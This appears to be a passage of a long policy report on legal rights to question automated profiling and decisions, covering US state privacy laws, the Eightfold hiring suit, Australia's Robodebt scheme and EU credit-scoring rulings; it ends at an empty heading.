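Making a request takes little effort. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *MCDPA Template Letter sub g* has a space to describe the decision, fields to identify the person and boxes to tick for the information wanted. It requires no evidence. The company has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it needs them. If it refuses to act, the person can appeal to the company itself, which then has 45 days to respond and can extend that by 60. A company that uses both extensions could take 195 days to give its final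 answer, and the statute does not require it to keep a flat or a place on a course open in the meantime.

A company's duty is less clear when someone questions a result but the data are correct. The template includes a request to "contest and request review of the outcome", but the statute guarantees a re-evaluation only for inaccurate data and does not specify who decides whether the data are inaccurate. In practice the company will judge first. Marta could argue that "unsteady income" is itself inaccurate personal data, since the Act's definition covers any information linked to an identifiable person. If that argument succeeded, she could use the right to a re-evaluation against an unsupported inference as well as a wrong record. Otherwise she would get an explanation and perhaps some advice, but no new decision.

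Other provisions make errors harder to find. A company does not have to reveal trade secrets, which could include a model's weights. It is also barred from showing people the Social Security or account numbers it holds for them, although a wrong number can cause two people's files to be mixed up. The definitions in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Digital and Data Privacy* also exclude information lawfully available from government records from personal data, so a landlord that relied on a mistaken eviction record from a public court file could argue that the record was not covered.

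### Who is exempt in Minnesota

The Act defines significant decisions as those that grant or deny loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs, health care or essential goods and services, but it exempts many of the organisations that make these decisions. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Scope; Exclusions*, the Act does not apply to government bodies, banks, credit unions, insurance companies or most small businesses. It also exempts health records and financial data that other laws regulate. Colleges under the state's Office of Higher Education have until July 2029 to comply. The Act generally covers a larger company only if it handles the data of at least 100,000 Minnesotans, or about one resident in 58. The threshold is 25,000 for companies that earn over a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data.

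Marta could not use the Act against her bank. A job applicant would struggle too, because the Act excludes data that a business collects from applicants and uses only for their applications, and its definition of a consumer leaves out anyone acting in an employment context. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with Elkins's statement that the right covers decisions about jobs.

Activities that the FCRA regulates are exempt as well. *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act (“MCDPA”)*, a consumer guide from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, says that people have a right to be re-evaluated if, for example, a company rejects them for housing because of an outdated credit report. But a landlord that uses a credit report as the FCRA permits may be exempt, and the FCRA gives the tenant no right to a new decision. The guide warns that it simplifies the law. The right it describes is most likely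 to apply when the landlord got the wrong information from a source other than a consumer reporting agency.

### How Minnesota has enforced the law

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Attorney General Enforcement* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $7,500 for each violation and rules out private lawsuits. Until 31 January 2026, the attorney general had to give companies 30 days to correct a violation before suing them.

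The Minnesota Attorney General's Office received more than 200 complaints and sent dozens of warning letters in the first six months of the state's privacy act, according to its announcement *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act takes full effect* (2026). Many complaints concerned requests to delete data, and the letters dealt with matters such as privacy policies, consent and opt-out signals. The announcement mentions no complaint about profiling. *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that the office's privacy unit has six lawyers and one investigator, and that many complaints come from a small group of enthusiasts who like to test companies' procedures. Staff named opt-out signals and the misuse of sensitive data as priorities.

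In the first enforcement action, in November 2026, Polaris, which makes snowmobiles and other vehicles, agreed to pay $150,000 and change its practices (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris*, 2026). Minnesota had investigated the company jointly with California, which fined it $910,986. California found that Polaris made people confirm opt-out requests by email and that some of its trackers continued to send data to advertisers after visitors had opted out (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). Regulators could observe the trackers from outside, but to enforce the right to question a profile, they would have to examine how a company reached a particular decision and probably decide whether its data were accurate.

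### Connecticut and Colorado

Connecticut's legislature adopted a similar right in Public Act 25-113 in 2025, effective 1 July 2026. People can question a profiling result, learn the reason for it and review the data, but they can have the decision re-evaluated only if it concerned housing. The act also lowered the general size threshold to 35,000 consumers, so it covers smaller companies than Minnesota's law does.

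In May 2026, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone.

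After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role and the person's rights. The person can then correct factual errors in the data, but Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, a guide for employers, notes that companies need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. In Colorado, Marta therefore could not make the argument about "unsteady income" that she might make in Minnesota.

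She could still ask for human review. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the outcome, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply defer to the software. A reviewer who read Marta's two permanent contracts could overrule the inference even though every record was correct. But companies have to offer this review only where it is commercially reasonable, which leaves them room to refuse. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, adds that many of the industries most likely to use such technology are exempt.

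| | FCRA | Minnesota | Connecticut | Colorado (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the data? | Yes, the agency's file | Yes, the data used in profiling | Yes, the data used in profiling | Yes, on request |
| Can they correct a wrong record? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must anyone reconsider the decision? | No | If the data were wrong | If the data were wrong and the decision concerned housing | By human review, where commercially reasonable |
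| Can they sue the company? | Yes, for many violations | No | No | No |

Congress may override some of these rights. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office warns in *Attorney General Ellison strongly opposes federal SECURE Data bill* (2026) that a proposed federal privacy act would largely replace Minnesota's law with weaker protections.

### Job applicants' suit against Eightfold

Because the new state rights depend on attorneys general for enforcement, applicants who want to sue over a profile have returned to the FCRA. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik brought a class action in California against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers.

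The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* alleges that the company has scraped data on more than a billion workers, collects "sensitive and often inaccurate information" about applicants, and scores them from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers reject people with low scores before anyone reads their applications. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold sells consumer reports without following the FCRA, so applicants never learn what it holds on them and cannot correct it. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that they do not claim the scores are biased. Fortune (2026) compared the claim to credit agencies' duty to explain a low score.

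Much depends on whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The FCRA's definition covers companies that, for a fee, regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A report can concern someone's character or personal characteristics, and employment is one of the listed uses. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", and a profile that applies them to an applicant seems to fit. Eightfold's natural defence is that it only provides software with which employers assess their own applicants. That defence would be weaker if the plaintiffs can prove that Eightfold adds information from beyond the application and the employer's records.

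Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March and had until 20 April to ask the court to dismiss it, according to the training company AI CERTs. At the end of April the case was before the federal district court for Northern California, so the *Ramirez* decision applies. If Eightfold sent inaccurate profiles to employers, the applicants resemble the 1,853 people in that case whose alerts reached creditors. Their complaints about missing notices and consent are easier to challenge, because they would have to show that the omissions harmed them. If they could not, the federal court would normally return those claims to the state court.

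A victory would help applicants most in correcting wrong records. An employer would have to give them a copy of the report before rejecting them. If the score was part of the report, they would see it, even though an exception lets the agency leave scores out of its own disclosures. They could then dispute a false job title or a missing degree. An applicant who objected to a score of 2 or to the label "introvert" would have a harder time, since an agency has no obvious way to verify either.

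## Robodebt: debts inferred from averaged income in Australia

Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government told about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019 that they had to repay welfare benefits. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion in all and later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for doing so, as the Federal Court judge Murphy recounted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

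The debts came more from a faulty inference than from faulty records. Software divided a person's annual income from tax data evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. Most of these people, like the American job applicant who objects to a score, had no false entry to correct. But Australian law specified which income counted, so a court could check the inference against the statute.

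### How averaging created a debt

Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, paid benefits such as Newstart Allowance for unemployed people and Austudy for students. The amount depended on the person's income each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks. Centrelink compared these reports with the annual income that employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office.

Before 2015, officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, treated the tax data as sufficient proof unless the person disproved it. It planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and after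 moving the process online in September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. These figures come from a later public inquiry, a Royal Commission, whose overview is reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The software divided a person's income by the number of fortnights in the employment period the employer reported. Employers could report just the financial year, in which case the software divided by 26. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and counted anything paid above that amount as a debt.

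In a simplified example, Ben earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work. He then loses his job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year and correctly reports that he has no income. Under the benefit rules, the first A$150 of income a fortnight (the free area) does not affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents (the taper). His employer has given the whole financial year as his period of employment.

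| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | 13 × A$425 = A$5,525 |

Every input is correct. The employer paid Ben A$26,000, and he earned nothing while he was on benefit. The only false figure is the A$1,000 of income that the software inferred for each fortnight of his claim. Centrelink often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring his debt to A$6,077.50.

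If Ben's employer had given the exact dates of his job, the software would have spread his income over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. Exact dates would not have helped somebody whose hours changed within the same job. In real cases, some debts also had errors in the data or code. The software sometimes deleted income that people had reported, or failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice.

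### When averaging gives the right answer

Averaging is accurate if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. Under the simplified rules above, the total can also be right when income varies, as long as the person was on benefit throughout, always earned more than the free area and never earned enough to lose the whole benefit. Each extra dollar then reduces the benefit by 50 cents, whichever fortnight it falls in. The method fails when the average includes high earnings from a time when the person was not claiming, as Ben's did.

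Few of the people Centrelink pursued had steady incomes. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), by two Victoria Legal Aid lawyers, notes that 79 per cent were on Newstart, Austudy or Youth Allowance, benefits whose recipients tend to have casual and unstable work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in an Austaxpolicy article that a student's annual income often combines months of study with months of full-time work, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

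A mismatch could still indicate a real overpayment, just as a missing return journey could indicate that a British family had emigrated. But someone like Ben who reports his income honestly will always show a mismatch, because his reports cover only half the year.

### What people had to prove

Centrelink first sent the person a letter saying that its income figures differed from the tax office's and asking them to confirm or update the figures online. If the person did not reply, or sent too little evidence, Centrelink averaged the tax data and demanded repayment. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect most debts to be based on averaging. Some people had moved house since their claim and never saw the letter.

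Replying could also lead to a false debt. A 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman report, reprinted in part by North Coast Voices (2017), criticised the letter for asking people to "confirm" their income without clearly explaining the consequences. Ben might have truthfully confirmed that he earned A$26,000, and Centrelink would then have averaged it. The letter also left out the compliance helpline's telephone number. According to the Royal Commission, staff did this deliberately to make people respond online.

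To disprove a debt, people needed payslips or bank statements showing what they had earned each fortnight. These could be hard to find, because the department was looking at income from up to five years earlier, and its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Some people did not want to ask their former employers, because they had left on bad terms or were embarrassed to reveal they had been on benefits.

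Bank statements were easier to get, but they show take-home pay on the day it arrived, which may not match gross earnings for a particular fortnight. The Ombudsman received complaints that staff had refused to accept bank statements.

Victoria Legal Aid calls this a reverse onus because people had to disprove a debt that the government had not established. Centrelink enforced these debts even though it had the legal power to get pay records from employers and banks. It could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, and send debt collectors after people who no longer claimed benefits.

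Victoria Legal Aid's clients were often told that Centrelink would not reconsider a debt until they sent payslips or bank statements. Only 1.1 per cent of debts went through the formal internal review that the law provided, and in many of those reviews the officer averaged the person's income again.

### The government's defence

Ministers argued that the government was recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it and had not changed how it assessed income. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In early 2017, amid widespread reports of false debts, the responsible minister insisted that "the system is working well", according to an opposition politician quoted by Pro Bono Australia (2017).

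Centrelink had compared benefit records with tax data for years before Robodebt. It had also used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that the average matched their actual income, whereas Robodebt applied averaging automatically.

The legal defence was that averaging was a last resort. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that Centrelink could rely on averaged income if someone had been given a chance to provide better information and had not done so. The advice cited no statute or court decision. People who have been overpaid should not be able to keep the money by ignoring letters, but a failure to reply is not evidence that someone earned the same amount every fortnight. Averaging was also not really a last resort, because Centrelink could have asked the employer.

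The Ombudsman's 2017 report also gave the government some support. It criticised the planning and clarity of the online system but called it "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. The system could calculate debts accurately only if it had a person's actual fortnightly earnings. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. The Royal Commission later found that the Department of Social Services had helped to obtain the Ombudsman's report by deception.

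### Tribunal decisions that the government ignored

People who disagreed with a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a merits review. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions that Robodebt was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He found that averaging was not strong enough evidence of a debt, and that people on benefits did not have to produce payslips to avoid one (The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023)).

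Carney was not the only tribunal member to reject debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission found 431 decisions, beginning in 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because Centrelink had used averaging. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering whether the law allowed it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains why the decisions against averaging had so little effect. The first tier of the tribunal heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the government did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar ones that followed.

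A person who won an appeal therefore cleared only their own debt, and the department kept using the same method on everyone else. The next person to appeal could not read the earlier decisions and had to make the argument again. According to The New Daily, Carney said the department usually appealed quickly when a decision threatened a major policy.

In September 2017 Carney learned by email that he would not get another term on the tribunal, though the Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was part of an attempt to avoid scrutiny. He published his legal argument in a journal in 2018. His article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz, which advised in an August 2018 draft that the law did not permit averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

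### The Masterton and Amato cases

Victoria Legal Aid wanted a higher court ruling that the government could not ignore. Its first client was Madeleine Masterton, who had worked part-time while studying. In June 2018 Centrelink claimed A$3,725.04 from her and added a 10 per cent penalty. In February 2019 she asked the Federal Court to rule that the demand was unlawful. Within a week, Centrelink reduced the debt to A$602.87. It then recalculated the debt without averaging, accepted the income she had originally reported and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that the court no longer had a dispute to decide.

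Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case in June 2019 for Deanna Amato. She had worked for one employer throughout the 2011–12 financial year, but changed from full-time to casual work in February, when she began studying. She received Austudy for six fortnights between April and June. By averaging her income over the whole year, Centrelink overestimated her earnings in those fortnights almost fourfold.

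Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left. She learned of the debt only when the agency took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) puts the debt at A$2,754, while the 2020 article by her lawyers gives A$3,215.38.

After she sued, Centrelink obtained her pay records and concluded that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Its own calculations, which her lawyers later got through a freedom of information request, showed that it had underpaid her by just over A$480.

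The government conceded the case in a letter to the Federal Court on 25 November 2019, before the hearing. Two days later, with both sides' consent, the court declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not show that Amato owed the debt. According to the reasons attached to the order, Centrelink had assumed that she earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. It had no evidence for this, and her own reports from 2012 were evidence against it, so its conclusion was irrational in law.

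Centrelink's method was also circular. Centrelink rejected Amato's reports because they differed from the average, but the average could be right only if her reports were wrong. Her payslips confirmed that the debt was false, but she could show that it was unlawful without them.

The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, and paid her A$92 in interest. A week before the court's order, news had emerged that Centrelink would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

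### The class action and the Royal Commission

The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019. In its defence, the government accepted that averaging could not establish a debt but argued that it could keep the money if a person had actually been overpaid. In May 2020 it gave up most of this argument in practice by promising to refund everything people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. It also cancelled the unpaid debts.

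The parties settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The government agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time it had held their money. About 394,000 people qualified. The court also declared a debt invalid if it depended only on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person's earnings were likely to have been constant. Averaging could therefore still support a debt where, for example, a contract showed a fixed wage.

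About 202,000 of the 648,000 members of the class received nothing. Most of them had debts that Centrelink had calculated from payslips, bank statements or other information they had provided. Their lawyers argued that these debts were also unlawful, because Centrelink had obtained the information through Robodebt notices. Murphy thought that claim would probably fail. Some of the mismatches had evidently led to real overpayments, and a person whose debt was unlawful might still have owed money.

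Murphy saw little evidence in 2021 that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later published its report and thousands of internal documents. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department then advised that legislation would be needed, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said none was needed and did not mention averaging. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

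In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted Holmes's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes made 57 recommendations. They included giving people affected by automated decisions a clear route to a review, and having agencies release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. She also recommended that the body replacing the tribunal publish important first-tier social security decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people Holmes had referred to the commission.

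The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes another Centrelink practice, separate from Robodebt, called income apportionment. When a person's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights and it was unclear on which days they had earned the money, officials spread the pay across both, in situations where the law did not allow it. As with Robodebt's averaging, this could assign income to a fortnight in which the person had not earned it, although the pay was spread over a period much shorter than a year.

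### The second settlement

The Royal Commission's documents gave the class members grounds for a new claim, misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knew their actions were unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the risk of harm. In September 2024 two members applied to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement after mediation in July 2025, and Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

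On top of the earlier A$112 million, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The company that funded the appeal receives A$35 million of the compensation. About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026.

People who repaid an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without providing evidence, unless a later recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as the government had taken. Those excluded by a recalculation, and people who never paid anything, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment but requires evidence of the harm. One class member objected that people who had been in severe hardship now had to prove harm from a period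 when they had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records. Beach approved the terms and noted that the fixed payments spare people with smaller claims most of the work of proving harm.

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says in its notice *New robodebt class action settlement* that Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individual assessments in mid-2028.

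### The I-CAN tool for disability funding

A new dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. On 14 May 2026, the government introduced a bill to change the scheme (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub*, 2026), and Parliament has passed it (NDIS notice, 2026). The government plans to use the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN) to determine how much funding people receive.

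Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the I-CAN tool, which would affect about 800,000 people. She also reports that it may legally be a medical device, but that nobody has asked the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, to approve it. The government calls I-CAN the gold standard. Weisenberger relies on an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate, so her article justifies asking for the validation evidence but does not establish that the tool's results are wrong. Good evidence would show that different assessors reach similar results for the same person, and that the resulting funding covers the support people need.

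An I-CAN result would be harder for an individual to disprove than a Robodebt. Amato's payslips showed what she had earned, but no document records exactly how much support a person needs. Someone disputing the result would probably have to rely on reports from clinicians and carers, which a reviewer would have to weigh against the assessment.

The amended law and new planning rules determine whether a tribunal may change the result. The department planned to consult on those rules in 2026. A tribunal with full power to review the merits could prefer the clinician's report and set the funding itself. If it could only order another assessment, the same tool might produce the same result.

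## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to challenge a credit score

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The customer, whom court documents call CK, asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. In her case, the Court of Justice of the EU, the highest court on EU law, ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of how software reached a decision about them.

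A credit score predicts whether someone will pay future bills, so no existing record can directly disprove it. CK therefore could not answer the assessment with a payslip, the way Deanna Amato could answer Centrelink. To look for errors, she needed the agency to tell her what data it had used and how it had calculated the score.

### A high score and a refusal

The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency formerly called Bisnode. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which applies to automated decisions. The agency appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had sent her a score and said it had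 given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour, because she could not tell from what the agency had told her how it had arrived at the score. The agency gave her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had already met its obligation. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

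That court noticed that the agency's account did not fit the outcome. Richard de la Tour (2024) explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the score the agency had disclosed to CK was particularly high, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy at all. He was the Advocate General in the case, an official who advises the Court of Justice before it rules.

The agency may have sent the operator a different score from the one it sent CK, or its explanation may have left out whatever counted against her. Either way, the contradiction is strong evidence that she did not receive a true account of the decision. It is weaker evidence that she was creditworthy, because the high score could have been wrong.

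The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert thought CK needed the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, as well as the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which everyone received the same value. If the agency treated all people aged 30 to 39 alike, for example, recording her age as 34 instead of 36 would have made no difference to her score.

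CK also had to be able to check that the formula was the real one. A company could invent a formula that gave the right score for one person, but it would struggle to invent one that also fitted many others. The expert therefore wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. De la Tour put the number at 25 or more comparable cases. The people in them would be identifiable, which created a problem because they had privacy rights too.

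### What the agency had to explain

The Vienna court paused the case and asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a press release, explains that a ruling on such a question settles the meaning of EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Court of Justice therefore did not decide whether CK's score was right.

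The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in producing the result. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because most people could not use it. The agency cannot avoid its duty to explain by arguing that its system is too complicated.

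The Court suggested that the agency might do this by telling her how far different data would have led to a different result. The agency could tell her, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Like the bank's advice to Marta, such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still hide an error, so CK should also ask for her data. The right to see and check that data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the provision on explanations.

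The Court held that if the agency had never given CK the profile it made for the operator, she could demand it under her right of access. The agency also had to explain why that profile differed from the score it had disclosed.

The ruling gave CK less than the expert had recommended. The expert thought CK needed the formula and all its values to understand and challenge the profile, but the Court held that the GDPR does not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm. CK might therefore receive an explanation that she could follow but not verify by repeating the calculation, in which case someone else would have to verify it for her.

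### Weighing trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal data about other people.

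This takes the first decision about secrecy away from the company, which Minnesota's exemption for trade secrets does not do. A judge could also use the expert's comparison cases to check whether the formula reproduced the other 25 scores, without telling CK whose they were.

The disadvantage, which the Vienna court raised, is that the person may not see the details she needs for her challenge. A judge can check the arithmetic but may not know that a factor describes CK's life inaccurately. It could help if the agency showed her the values it assigned to her and kept those for other ages and addresses secret.

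### How producing a score became a decision

CK's right to an explanation from the agency depended on an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman called OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

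If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score. SCHUFA would have been exempt because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), partly to avoid this gap.

The Court read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's scoring also met the article's other conditions. It was automated, and its effects were significant because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Producing the score was therefore a decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

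The Court did not set a percentage for how often refusal must follow a low score. A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score is in the same position as the banks in the SCHUFA case. If another lender's staff examine such applicants' income and savings and then approve many of them, the agency could argue that its score was only one piece of evidence.

Producing such a score is unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. A law that authorises scoring must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors. This requirement gives a person grounds to question the method as well as the data.

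German law already had such a rule. A company could use a score to decide on a contract only if the data were demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised method, and the score could not rest on address data alone. The German court that referred OQ's case doubted whether this rule could authorise SCHUFA's work, since it regulated the use of scores and not their production.

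### Whether an inference can be inaccurate

An explanation may convince someone that her score is wrong, but Article 16 of the GDPR gives her a right to correct only inaccurate personal data. Two older rulings of the Court of Justice bear on whether this right covers inferences. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 article by the Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt, discusses both rulings.

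In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands asked for the internal memos in which officials had analysed their applications. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in the memos were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. An applicant cannot check a legal argument for accuracy in the way she can check whether an official has recorded her nationality correctly, and the Court thought that data protection law was not meant to give people access to government documents in general.

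The Court took a broader view of personal data in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, even though the comments were opinions. But he could not use the right of correction to improve his answers afterwards, because a wrong answer accurately recorded what he had known on the day. The data would be inaccurate if somebody had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some pages, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought.

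A credit score resembles the examiner's comments more than the legal analysis, because it is an assessment of a particular person. Under the reasoning in *Nowak*, CK could have it corrected if the agency had calculated it from someone else's file or had not followed its own formula. If the agency had followed its formula correctly, the score would accurately record its assessment, even if that assessment was unsound, and Article 16 would probably not help her.

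Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the Court has confined data protection law mainly to the information that goes into a decision. People who want to challenge how they were evaluated must rely on the law of the sector concerned. This makes sense for exams, because an examination board can judge better than a data protection authority whether a candidate deserved to pass. Applicants for residence permits can usually appeal too. But a phone operator can generally choose its customers, and CK had no comparable appeal against a poor assessment of her finances.

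Statistics about groups are even harder to correct. In a separate credit-scoring case, an Austrian court held that a general statistical value does not become personal data merely because an agency uses it to calculate someone's score, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. Suppose an agency lowers a woman's score because it believes that 20 per cent of people in her district fail to pay their bills, when the true figure is 5 per cent. On the court's reasoning, she could not have the 20 per cent figure corrected as her personal data. The court left open whether the agency had to disclose such values when explaining its logic.

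### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right to close this gap. It would cover "high-risk inferences", which they define as those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but help determine important decisions. A credit score fits this definition because it is a prediction and can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

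Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data were an acceptable basis for it, why the inference was relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method were accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, a person could challenge an inference she thought unreasonable.

Suppose an agency lowers people's scores if they have moved house three times in five years. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, it has to tell a woman who has moved three times that this counted against her. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, it would also have to show that frequent moves predict unpaid bills and explain why it is fair to count the moves. She could reply that her employer had sent her to three cities. That would give a reviewer a reason to doubt that the pattern applied to her, though it would not refute the pattern in general.

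The proposal predates the *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* rulings, which have met part of the need for it. People can now see a profile an agency has created about them and learn how the agency created it. The duty to use appropriate statistical methods resembles Wachter and Mittelstadt's third point. But the rulings do not clearly give people the right to have a score changed because the inference behind it is unreasonable.

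### Objections to the proposal

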